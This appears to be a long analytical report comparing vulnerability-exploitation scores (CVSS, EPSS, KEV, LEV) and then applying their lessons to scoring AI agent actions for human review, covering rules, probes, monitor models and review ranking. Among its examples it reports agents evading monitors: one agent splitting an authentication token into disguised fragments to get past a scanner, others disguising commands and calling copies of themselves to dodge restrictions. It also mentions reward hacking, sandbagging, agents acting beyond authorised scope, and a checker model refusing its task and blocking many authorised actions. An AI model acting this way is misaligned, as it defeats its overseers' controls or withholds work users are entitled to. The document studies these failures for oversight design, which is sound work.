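The CVSS rule selects about 121,000 flaws and the EPSS rule about 14,000. A team following CVSS would fix about 17 flaws for each one that attackers tried to use, and a team following EPSS would fix about two.

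The advantage of EPSS over CVSS looks just as large when effort is fixed. Jacobs and colleagues compared the scores at the effort needed to fix about 15% of all published flaws. Choosing flaws by CVSS covered 33.5% of those attacked in the next month, while choosing by EPSS version 3 covered 90.4%. An organisation's own results will differ because none runs all the software in the CVE catalogue, but EPSS can also reduce the work on a single system. Guidance from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, describes a security officer facing 3,000 flaws before a deadline. EPSS gives 95% of them less than a 1% chance of exploitation, which leaves 150 to look at first.

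The comparison favours EPSS in one respect, since its developers trained it on the kind of outcome they used to judge it. An exploitation attempt that would crash a web page counts the same as one that would expose a hospital's records, so a team that cares about damage still needs to combine the probability with some measure of impact. The developers also cannot separate criminals' attempts from those of researchers testing the internet, although they believe the researchers' share is small.

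Outsiders can't repeat the developers' test either. FIRST does not share the attack data, the model or its code, partly because of agreements with the commercial partners. CERT/CC criticised this opacity in 2022, when version 2 was in use. The scores are public, so anyone with separate records of attacks can check them, but few organisations have such records.

### Reading the score as a probability

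Jacobs and colleagues checked version 3's calibration by plotting the predicted probability for each group of flaws against the share that attackers tried to exploit in the next 30 days. Perfect calibration would put every point on the diagonal, and version 3's points lay close to it.

They also reported a Brier score, or average squared error, of 0.0162 and called this very low. But a constant forecast also scores low when attacks are uncommon. Sensors detected attempts to exploit nearly 8,000 of about 192,000 flaws that month, or roughly 4%, so giving every flaw a 4% chance would have scored about 0.04. Version 3 improved on that by about 60%.

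Analysts can combine calibrated probabilities for several flaws, whereas adding up their CVSS scores would produce a meaningless number. If a server has 20 flaws, each with a 2% score, the chance that sensors will record an attempt to exploit at least one of them is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, provided the attacks are independent.

However, the 33% is the chance of an attempt somewhere in the sensors' networks, and most attacks reach few organisations. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that half of all known exploited flaws never appeared in more than 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% reached more than one in ten. A company that reads a 50% EPSS score as an even chance of being attacked itself will usually greatly overestimate its danger.

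### KEV: a list of confirmed cases

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) lists flaws that attackers have already exploited. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) explains that, to be listed, a flaw must also have a CVE identifier, affect systems used by the US government or critical infrastructure, and have a fix or workaround. In December 2024 the catalogue listed 1,228 of about 260,000 CVEs.

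Jacobs and colleagues tested KEV as a complete repair policy, using the list as it stood on 1 December 2022. A team that fixed every flaw on the list and no others would have achieved 53.2% efficiency with only 0.5% effort. Its coverage would have been 5.9%, because KEV held 866 flaws in a month when sensors detected attempts to exploit nearly 8,000. Fixing every flaw with an exploit in Metasploit, a widely used attack toolkit for security testers, would have achieved 60.5% efficiency and 14.9% coverage for almost twice the effort.

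KEV lists flaws with confirmed attacks, but its efficiency is only about one half, partly because attacks often come in bursts and then stop, while an entry generally stays in KEV for good. Cyentia Institute's *Why does EPSS score some CVEs on the KEV so low?* found just under 100 KEV flaws that EPSS's partners had seen attackers use in the past but not in September 2023. Other entries involve attacks that the partners' sensors are badly placed to detect, such as those that start from inside a computer.

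EPSS treats a KEV listing as an input, not an outcome, because the listing gives only one date, after the attack, and does not show whether attempts continued. But unlike the sensor records, KEV contains only cases that a person has confirmed, involving flaws that matter to organisations the US government wants to protect. Two groups of critics therefore used KEV to test EPSS.

### Does EPSS predict attacks?

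Koscinski and colleagues looked up the EPSS scores of all 1,226 flaws then in KEV. They took the score on the first of each month from May 2021 to December 2024 and excluded any dated after CISA listed the flaw. Only 19.9% of the flaws had reached 50% before they were listed, and 8.3% had reached 90%. Another 22.4% had no score before they were listed. The researchers concluded that EPSS may not be a reliable predictor of exploitation.

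Parla (2024) reached a similar view in a smaller study, *Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV*, which examined 250 flaws that CISA added to its KEV list between March 2023 and July 2024, when EPSS version 3 was in use. More than two-thirds scored below 36% just before they were listed. Parla took that cutoff from the developers' paper, where it gave the best balance of efficiency and coverage.

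Among the 90 flaws in Parla's study with CVSS scores of at least 9, EPSS scores differed greatly by age. All but two of the flaws from 2022 or earlier had high EPSS scores before CISA listed them. Of the 57 newer flaws, 42 had consistently low scores, mostly in single digits. Another six had scores of around 36% that jumped the day after the listing.

Some of the high scores came late too. A flaw in Apache Flink, a data-processing program, had a 90% score for over a year before it entered KEV in May 2024, but the security company Palo Alto Networks had already reported widespread attacks on it in the winter of 2020–21. Parla also says that under version 2, the score for Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in a logging tool, fell by more than 30 points when someone withdrew a Metasploit module and recovered about 25 days later when the module returned. The flaw hadn't changed in the meantime, and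 new variants of the attack code were still appearing.

Empirical Security dismisses complaints about particular vulnerabilities as anecdotes and wants critics to judge all the predictions together, more than 250,000 for version 4. FIRST adds that users should compare EPSS with the alternatives rather than with perfection.

That answer addresses the complaint about a single famous flaw, but it works less well against a study of 1,226 flaws, which is large enough to show a pattern. Still, the critics' figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because accurate forecasts can produce many such "misses". If 200,000 flaws each have a 1% chance of attack, attackers will use about 2,000 of them, all with low scores. The KEV studies selected flaws that attackers had used and measured how many had scored highly. This is a measure of coverage, and a score that gave every flaw 90% would have achieved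 perfect coverage. Neither study measured how many other flaws a team would have had to fix.

A 50% cutoff is also strict. In FIRST's own test on attacks from October 2023, it covered only about 45% of the flaws that attackers tried to exploit, with an efficiency of about 85%. A 10% cutoff covered 63%. Even so, the 19.9% that Koscinski and colleagues found is less than half of 45%, and leaving out the flaws that had no score raises it only to about 26%. Their data included the weaker first two versions, and monthly readings can miss a rise just before a listing, but Parla found a similar pattern with version 3.

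The most likely explanation is that the two sides tested different abilities. Sensors recorded attempts to exploit 12,243 flaws over six and a half years, and attackers tried nearly 8,000 of those in December 2022 alone. Most flaws attacked in any one month are therefore probably old targets that attackers keep returning to. These tend to have public attack code and support in scanning tools, which the model uses as inputs. The final test also split training and test data by date, not by flaw, so the model had already trained on many of the same targets. It could be accurate overall and still do poorly on newly published flaws, and the critics' data consist mostly of flaws at the point when somebody first confirmed an attack.

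There is therefore good evidence that EPSS can predict which of many known flaws attackers will try to exploit in the next month, and it does this far better than CVSS. The evidence that it warns of first attacks is weak. Its developers could settle this by publishing coverage and efficiency for flaws with no earlier recorded attack. Both KEV studies predate versions 4 and 5, so they do not show whether the newer models are better at warning of first attacks.

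Koscinski and colleagues also found that four scoring systems hardly agreed on 600 Microsoft flaws, but this is weak evidence about which system is right. They sorted the scores into bands and calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was between −0.01 and 0.03 in every comparison between different systems. Much of the disagreement came from the bands, because CVSS scored more than half of the flaws at 7 or above, while EPSS gave nearly all of them a probability below 10%. With bands of equal width, two systems could rank every flaw in the same order and still show no agreement.

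Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four systems. Of the 13 flaws in the sample that were in KEV, CVSS scored 12 at 7 or higher. EPSS scored nine below 10% and one above 70%, and had no score for the other three. CVSS did well partly because it rated so many flaws highly, and a team following it would have had hundreds of flaws to fix to reach those 12.

### Estimating attacks that nobody confirmed

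In May 2025 Peter Mell, then at NIST, and Jonathan Spring of CISA proposed a way to find flaws missing from KEV. Their Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities metric (LEV) uses a flaw's old EPSS scores to estimate the probability that someone has already observed an attack on it. It divides the time since the flaw's first score into 30-day windows and takes the EPSS score from the start of each one:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

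Each term in brackets is the chance of no attack in one window, and the product is the chance of no attack in any of them. If the last window is shorter than 30 days, the formula reduces that window's score in proportion.

Small probabilities accumulate quickly. Mell and Spring give the example of a flaw in SupportCandy, a plug-in for the website software WordPress. Over 20 windows, the flaw's EPSS score never exceeded 16% and was usually around 5%, yet its LEV was 70%.

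Mell and Spring treat the result as a lower bound. They argue that EPSS ignores past attacks and that attackers who have used a flaw once are likely to use it again, so the scores of such flaws are too low. That is reasonable for flaws that attackers have already used. But the formula requires the chance of a first attack, and by the same reasoning, the scores are too high for flaws with no attack so far. If 100 flaws each score 5% every month, and attackers use the same five every month and never use the other 95, the scores are perfectly calibrated. After 20 months, LEV gives each flaw a 64% chance of past attack, which implies that 64 flaws have been attacked when only five have.

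Real attacks are less regular than that, but the December 2022 figures suggest that they do return to the same targets. Mell and Spring acknowledge that wrongly assuming independence is one possible source of error, and that the metric's margin of error is unknown. They asked companies for attack records to test the metric.

LEV cannot replace KEV either. Even a list of every flaw with a LEV above 10% would include less than 60% of KEV's entries, since attackers use many flaws whose scores stay low. LEV is more convincing as a source of leads. Several hundred flaws had a LEV of almost 100%, and many of them were missing from the KEV lists that Mell and Spring checked. An analyst can look for evidence of attacks on those flaws and add the confirmed ones to the list. If the formula has overestimated, the analyst wastes some time searching.

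### What AI oversight would need

EPSS's developers could learn a score from outcomes because they had an outcome that machines could recognise, a fixed period in which to look for it, and sensors that detected it regardless of which vulnerabilities anyone planned to repair. A company trying to predict which of its AI agents' actions will cause harm can reproduce some of these conditions.

The fixed period is the easiest part to copy. The company could follow each action for 30 days and record whether harm came to light. Software with a flaw stays in use and can produce a new result every month, but each action would produce only one, so the model would have to learn from groups of similar actions, such as all deletions of customer records.

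Defining the outcome is harder, because two reviewers may disagree about whether an output was harmful. The company could choose something narrower that its systems already log, such as whether a person reversed the change or restored a file from backup. EPSS's developers made a similar compromise when they counted exploitation attempts instead of damage. A model trained on reversals would learn to predict mistakes that people notice and can undo, but not data leaks that go unnoticed.

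AI oversight mostly lacks independent sensors. A honeypot records an attempt on a flaw whatever the flaw's EPSS score, and an intrusion detector can record one even on a system whose owner has already fixed the flaw, so repairs do not erase the evidence. But when a reviewer blocks an AI agent's action, nobody sees what the action would have done. Customer complaints and security alarms offer some evidence from outside the review queue, but they cover only certain kinds of harm. Companies also have no equivalent of the CVE identifier that would let them recognise the same failure in each other's records and pool their cases.

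The main obstacle may be where the examples come from rather than how many there are. In the earlier example of a company whose agents carry out 100,000 actions a day, reviewers find 60 harmful ones daily. That is about 1,800 a month, compared with the 921 attacked flaws used to train the first EPSS model. But all 1,800 would come from the 1% of actions that the company had already picked out using its existing score.

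## How AI outputs and agent actions are scored for risk

Few operators have outcome records like those behind EPSS, so most score AI outputs using whatever they can measure while the model works. One signal is the type of action an agent is about to take, which a fixed rule checks. Others are the model's confidence in its answer, its internal activations, and the judgment of a second model that reads a transcript of the work.

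Each signal covers a different part of the risk. A rule can flag deleting a customer database as irreversible, but a person or a second model has to read the user's request to determine whether the user wanted the deletion.

### Fixed rules about the action

Software can enforce a rule that depends on something it can match exactly, such as a command, file path or web address. These rules take very little computation and give the same result every time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests letting automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending people those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. A rule can often match an irreversible command or an external address, but detecting novelty or low confidence requires other signals.

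Many rules that developers write are too general for software to match. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public files in which developers give Claude Code standing instructions for a project. Yan used a language model to pick out 870 security rules and compare them with the product's built-in controls, and two security practitioners checked a sample. Only about 4–16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how close the match had to be. The built-in controls can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command, but they can't enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens" because they can't search the contents of a commit. A team could write its own scanner for secrets, but other rules depend on facts the software may not have, such as whether a manager approved the action. Yan's method found about two-thirds of the security rules in the files, and the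 percentages don't cover the rest.

An agent can also reach a forbidden result in a way the rule doesn't cover. For example, a rule against a delete command does not match a Python script that deletes the same files. Rules that allow actions can be too broad. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule by June 2026 that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed anything run through Python or a similar interpreter, which in practice permits almost any command.

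### Confidence and internal states

When a model answers a question about a company's accounts, it takes no action that a rule could match. The operator can instead estimate how confident the model is. The estimate that takes the least computation uses the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) as it wrote. In another method, P(True), the operator shows the model its own answer and measures the probability it gives to judging that answer "true" rather than "false". In a third, the operator repeats the question several times and counts how many answers agree.

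These methods work poorly when a model makes the same mistake every time. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) measured how common such errors are in answers to financial questions and tested whether a probe of the model's activations could find them.

Wang tested three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on about 6,100 questions each from FinQA, a set that financial analysts wrote about the filings of S&P 500 companies. Every answer was a number, and software graded it with a 2% margin. The models got 30–40% of the questions wrong. To measure confidence, Wang took all the wrong answers and, to save computing time, only a weighted sample of the right ones. Wang then generated eight more answers to each of those questions and called the original answer confident if all eight matched it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong.

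The main probe was a logistic regression on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, averaged over the tokens of the answer. A second probe read the activations just before the model began to answer. Wang trained both on graded answers and tested them on filings that they had not seen. The study then ranked answers by each signal and counted the errors that reviewers would reach if they could read 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers. With a 20% budget, the coverage was:

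| Model | Errors counted | P(True) | Output signals combined | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | all | 37% | 38% | 38% | 45% |
| Qwen | confidently wrong | 23% | 25% | 38% | 40% |
| Llama | all | 36% | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| Llama | confidently wrong | 7% | 11% | 30% | 26% |
| Gemma | all | 32% | 38% | 39% | 44% |
| Gemma | confidently wrong | 22% | 22% | 34% | 33% |

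Reviewing 20% of the answers at random would catch about 20% of the errors in every row. Ranking by output signals caught 7–25% of the confidently wrong answers, and ranking by probes caught 26–40%, which still left most of them unread. For Llama, the output signals did much worse than chance because they put confident answers, including the wrong ones, near the bottom of the queue. Llama's figures are the least certain, since it gave only 329 confidently wrong answers and Wang tested the rankings on half of the data.

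Across all errors, the probe's advantage was smaller. The share of errors it caught was 7.5 percentage points higher than P(True)'s for Qwen (95% interval 3.4 to 11.6) and 12 points higher for Gemma (7.6 to 16.6), while for Llama it only matched the combined output signals. Results were similar with the other budgets. For Gemma, the probe caught 26% of errors with a 10% budget and 58% with a 30% budget, compared with 18% and 44% for P(True). Since 30% of Qwen's answers were wrong, even a perfect ranking would have caught only about two-thirds of its errors with a 20% budget.

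The probe may not work as well on other tasks. On TAT-QA, a second set of financial questions, its gain over P(True) was between 0 and 7 points, with a margin of about 12 points either way. A probe trained on one set and tested on the other usually did worse than the output signals. Operators would therefore need graded answers for each new task, and they would have to run the model themselves to access its activations. The study didn't test models with more than 9 billion parameters.

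Part of a probe's success may have little to do with what the model knows. Wang trained a probe on a copy of Qwen with random weights, and the probe still reached an AUROC of about 0.63, which it could only have done by using surface features of the text. A probe that ran before the model answered also caught about as many confidently wrong answers as one that read the answer, which suggests that both probes were partly detecting difficult questions.

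Probes appeal to operators mainly because they cost little to run. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* explains that checking every query with a separate model of similar ability can double the cost of running a system, whereas a probe uses activations that the model has already computed. Pairing a probe with a classifier can reduce both cost and errors. Probes can also detect misconduct. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score on a task, and describes probes that detect this signal.

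### A second model reading the transcript

A second model can compare the user's request with what the agent did, even in situations that nobody wrote a rule for. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested several models on agent transcripts from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Human reviewers had already labelled the misbehaviour in these transcripts. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. Researchers had typically produced the sandbagging by telling models to sabotage their tasks, so spontaneous cases might be harder or easier to spot.

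A 5% false-alarm rate is too high for many operators when harm is rare. At that rate, the company whose agents carry out 100,000 actions a day would get about 5,000 false alarms a day, five times as many as its reviewers can read. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case.

The result also depends on how much of the agent's work the second model reads. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proves that limiting errors in final answers does not by itself limit failures earlier in the run. Suppose 2% of accepted runs end in a wrong answer, and another 5% reach a correct answer after the agent has sent private data to the wrong service. Checking only the final answers would give a failure rate of 2%, when the true rate is 7%.

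Checking each action separately can miss harm too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the agent's first attempt. The agent then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while the program ran, so the complete token never appeared in one place.

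After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the agent's whole trajectory, meaning everything it has done so far in the task. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to review it. OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved before, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity.

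### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code uses fixed rules and a second model to decide whether the agent may act without asking the user. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Previously, users had to approve each action by default. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did.

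Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a cascade, in which cheap checks deal with most actions and more expensive ones handle the rest:

1. An allowlist lets through tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and text search, along with specific actions that the user has approved in advance.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead without a check, because developers can review them through version control.
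3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a fast filter. This is a language model with instructions to block when in doubt, and it answers yes or no without reasoning.
4. If the filter flags the action, the same model reads the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.

The model blocks actions under more than 20 default rules, which cover things like destroying data, disabling logs or sending internal files outside. Because a model applies the rules, they can cover an action's effect as well as its wording, so a deletion hidden in a script still counts. When the cascade blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to continue.

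Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data:

| Error | Fast filter alone | With the reasoning check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

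The reasoning check cut false alarms from about 850 to about 40. But it can only clear actions the filter has flagged, so it can add misses but not remove them. On the 52 overreaching actions, misses rose from three or four to nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) had not given it permission to overwrite the project's history.

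Fifty-two cases are too few to measure the miss rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample, nine misses would give a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. But Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. The data do support the claim that the reasoning check produces far fewer false alarms but more misses, since misses also roughly tripled on the 1,000 synthetic leaks.

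The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the checker into approving something, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. METR had a similar problem when investigating how OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Hall and Thompson, METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

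Anthropic also hides the results of the agent's actions, such as the web pages it has read, because attackers can plant instructions there. Without these results, the checker can't tell, for example, whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" found that ID in a list or made it up. When Anthropic included both the explanations and the results, the checker did worse on overreaching actions. When the checker saw only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest overreaching ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

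### Limits that the user never stated

Outside researchers recorded much higher error rates on tasks with unclear limits. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automatic checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The tasks were routine operations such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. For each one, the benchmark defined which items the agent could change, but the user's request often left some of those limits out. The researchers later added one sentence stating the limits and ran the checkers again on the same actions:

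| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Approved once limits were stated | Blocked once limits were stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20% | 2% |

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke limits that appeared in neither the request nor the results of earlier actions. A checker can't apply limits it wasn't given, so its approval is weak evidence of safety when the user's instructions are vague. For the same reason, the 54% does not mean that Claude Code lets through half of all dangerous actions.

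Using a stronger model did not solve the problem. A more capable OpenAI model approved 82 of Codex's 84 out-of-scope actions, while the usual checker approved 77 on a repeat run. Claude Opus 5.5 had one miss, compared with ten for Claude Code's usual model, but only because Opus refused to carry out the reasoning check and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In another set of tasks, Opus also blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions, while the usual model had blocked 23.

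Yang and colleagues also ran nine models through the same checking procedure. On average, the models approved 58% of the out-of-scope actions, and seeing the results of earlier actions did not help. When the researchers stated the limits, the models approved 9%, and only 2% when they also saw the results. Anthropic's decision to hide those results may therefore reduce accuracy more when users give precise instructions. The tests used ordinary operations tasks, so they don't measure how much hiding the results protects against planted instructions.

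The checkers were also inconsistent. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions the first time, then 10 and 16 when the researchers submitted the same actions two more times. An operator who ranks actions by a language model's score could see the same kind of variation around the cutoff.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

In March 2026, OpenAI said that a monitor running on GPT-5.4 Thinking covered 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic. The monitor read everything an agent saw and did, including its written reasoning, and gave suspicious cases a severity level. People reviewed the more severe cases within 30 minutes. OpenAI reported about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest level out of tens of millions of trajectories, so moderate alerts involved at most about one trajectory in 10,000.

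The monitor detected agents disguising commands to get past monitoring and calling other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions. OpenAI said it had found no real cases of sabotage or scheming, which is only modestly reassuring because the finding covers only behaviour that the monitor detected. OpenAI also made the opposite choice to Anthropic about whether the monitor sees the agent's reasoning. Written reasoning can reveal a harmful purpose behind an ordinary-looking action, if the model writes that purpose down, but it also gives the agent a chance to influence the monitor.

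Two outside researchers later examined how much of OpenAI's agent traffic the system covered. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise at the company by an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The two had access to OpenAI's code and the monitor's instructions, and studied the system as it stood on 21 July. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the system covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 99.9% figure, which dated from March and referred only to coding.

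Gaps of that size would matter however good the score was, because unmonitored actions never enter the review queue. If a company monitors 85% of its agents' actions and reviewers receive 60% of the harmful ones among them, reviewers receive 51% of all harmful actions, assuming harm is equally common in the unmonitored 15%.

OpenAI was already expanding the system during the exercise, extending monitoring while it paused some training for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By late October the system had itself become a cascade. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and then human response.

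### Blocking an action or referring it to a person

Auto mode is a gate, which stops an action before it happens, whereas a ranked queue leaves the decision to a person. The same scores can lead to quite different results in the two systems. Suppose the company with 100,000 daily actions, 100 of them harmful, used Anthropic's checker and got the same error rates as in Anthropic's tests:

| Checker | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Efficiency |
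|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 93 | about 8,490 | 1% |
| With the reasoning check | 83 | about 400 | 17% |

Used alone to block actions, the fast filter would interrupt the agents about 8,600 times a day, almost always unnecessarily. Adding the reasoning check would cut this to about 480, which is tolerable if the agents can usually find another way to do the work.

Reviewers with time for 1,000 actions could read all 480 and 520 more. The best place to look for those 520 would be the roughly 8,100 actions that the filter flagged and the reasoning check cleared, because about ten of the 17 missed harmful actions would be there. The other seven would be scattered among more than 91,000 actions that the filter never flagged. If reviewers picked the 520 at random from the cleared actions, they would find less than one harmful action a day. They could find more if the reasoning check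 gave each action a score instead of a yes or no, because they could then start with the cleared actions whose scores were closest to the cutoff. These estimates are rough because the miss rates come from the same 52 cases.

Anthropic used graded scores to study sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This gap does not prove that auto mode was safer, because users may have chosen different modes for different work. Using both ratings distinguishes cases that a severity scale alone would combine, such as a scheduled deletion of a production database and a mistaken one.

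A referral also takes time. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. But if a person takes 30 minutes to review the alert and make that decision, the agent can do a great deal of damage first unless something else pauses it. Gates therefore suit irreversible actions, while referral works better for actions that people can undo or that look suspicious only as part of a longer sequence.

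Auto mode refers some sessions to people based on the number of blocked actions. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An agent that tries one very dangerous action and then behaves normally may never reach that limit, while one that makes three minor mistakes in a row will.

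## Ranking by risk or by what a review would achieve

Sorting by risk sends reviewers first to the outputs most likely to be wrong, but reviewing some of these outputs does more good than reviewing others. One agent may have emailed a customer list to a stranger, while another may have put a doubtful figure in a draft report. The email is almost certainly harmful, but a reviewer who sees it an hour later can't get the list back. The figure has perhaps an even chance of being right, and a reviewer can check and correct it in a minute.

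### The value of a review

The value of a review is the expected loss it removes per unit of reviewer time. If nobody looks at an output, the expected loss is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the damage it would do. A review removes only the part of that loss that the reviewer can put right. Dividing by the time the review takes gives the rule that Park and colleagues propose:

review value = wrongness × correctability × impact / cost

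Wrongness is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong. Correctability runs from 0 to 1 and is the product of two ratings, one for whether the evidence shows what needs to change and one for whether there is a single clear correction.

Suppose two answers take equally long to review. The first has a 90% chance of being wrong, an impact of 2 and a correctability of 0.1, so its review value is 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.18. The second has a 50% chance of being wrong, an impact of 1 and a correctability of 1 because the correction is obvious, so its review value is 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5. A queue sorted by risk puts the first answer on top, although reviewing the second would achieve nearly three times as much.

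Ranking by risk times impact needs better risk scores than ranking by risk alone, because the size of the scores matters as well as their order. If one answer has a risk of 0.6 and an impact of 1, and another has a risk of 0.3 and an impact of 3, the second ranks higher, with 0.9 against 0.6. Squaring the risk scores keeps their order, but the first answer then ranks higher, with 0.36 against 0.27.

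When reviews take different amounts of time, the operator faces a knapsack problem, which is how to fill a limited space with objects of different sizes and values. Suppose a reviewer has 60 minutes left. One item would remove 10 units of expected loss in 10 minutes, and another would remove 54 units in 60 minutes. The first has the higher value per minute, but a reviewer who starts with it has no time for the second. The shortfall from sorting by value per minute, compared with the best possible selection, is always less than the value of the first item that no longer fits. It is therefore negligible for a team doing 1,000 short reviews a day, but it can be large for one that reads a few long transcripts.

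### A test on 720 answers

Park and colleagues tested the rule on answers about company accounts and scientific claims. Half of the 720 answers contained one of five kinds of deliberate error, and the researchers gave each kind a correctability and an impact. The table shows what happened when they ranked the answers by review value and selected the top 20%:

| Error | Correctability | Impact | Left unreviewed | Repairable under the test's rules |
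|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 7% | 60 of 60 |
| Reversed direction, such as a rise for a fall | 0.81 | 1 | 50% | 60 of 60 |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 78% | 32 of 60 |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 63% | 0 of 120 |
| Scope distortion | 0.09 | 2 | 100% | 0 of 60 |

Ranking by risk left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and ranking by review value left 60.0%, the lowest share possible with that budget. However, the risk ranking selected about 43 repairable answers, while the review-value ranking selected about 102. As a result, 88.1% of the wrong answers were still exposed after repair under the risk ranking, compared with 71.6% under the review-value ranking. Random selection would have left 91.1% exposed. When only 5% of the answers were wrong, the gain was smaller, with exposure falling from 63.2% under the risk ranking to 55.1% under the review-value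 ranking.

To achieve this gain, the rule passed over errors that are hard to fix. Every scope distortion, meaning an answer that misstates how widely a finding applies, stayed below the cutoff. Exposure, which weights the remaining errors by impact, rose from 0.549 to 0.668. An operator using this rule would fix more errors but leave more of the serious ones in place.

The result also depends on what reviewers are allowed to do. The test counts only repairs as successes, but a reviewer who can't work out the correct scope of a claim can still block the answer or pass it to a specialist. If blocking also counted as a success and reviewers recognised every error, both rankings would deal with about 40% of the wrong answers, and those left by the risk ranking would be less serious. Correctability therefore matters most when reviewers see outputs after release or when users need an answer, and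 less when a reviewer can stop an agent's action before it runs.

Another weakness is that the researchers assigned the weights instead of measuring them. The type of error also largely determines whether the test counts an answer as repairable, so some of the gain was built in. When the researchers randomly changed the ratings behind correctability by up to 0.1, review value still won every time, but when they changed them by up to 0.3, it won only 84% of the time. Raising all the ratings by 0.2 made review value slightly worse than risk alone, at 0.888 against 0.881. No human reviewers took part, so the test shows that the choice of ranking can matter a great deal, but not how much real reviewers would gain.

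### When stepping in does harm

Park and colleagues' rule leaves out the possibility that a review will spoil a correct output. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured this kind of damage using automatic interventions. They trained a small model to predict when an agent would fail. Whenever the predicted risk was high, their system either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent. The effect on the success rate is:

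change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Intervening helps only if p is greater than d / (r + d), where p is the share of tasks that would fail without intervention, r is the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of successes that it ruins.

In a pilot on simulated household tasks, one agent failed about 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d was about 56%. That put the break-even failure rate at 82%, so the formula predicted a small gain. On the full set of tasks, the better-supported method raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. But on a question-answering test, another agent's success rate fell from 64% to at most 38.5%. The drop came from that agent's poor response to interruption rather than from the failure predictor, which had an overall AUROC of 0.94.

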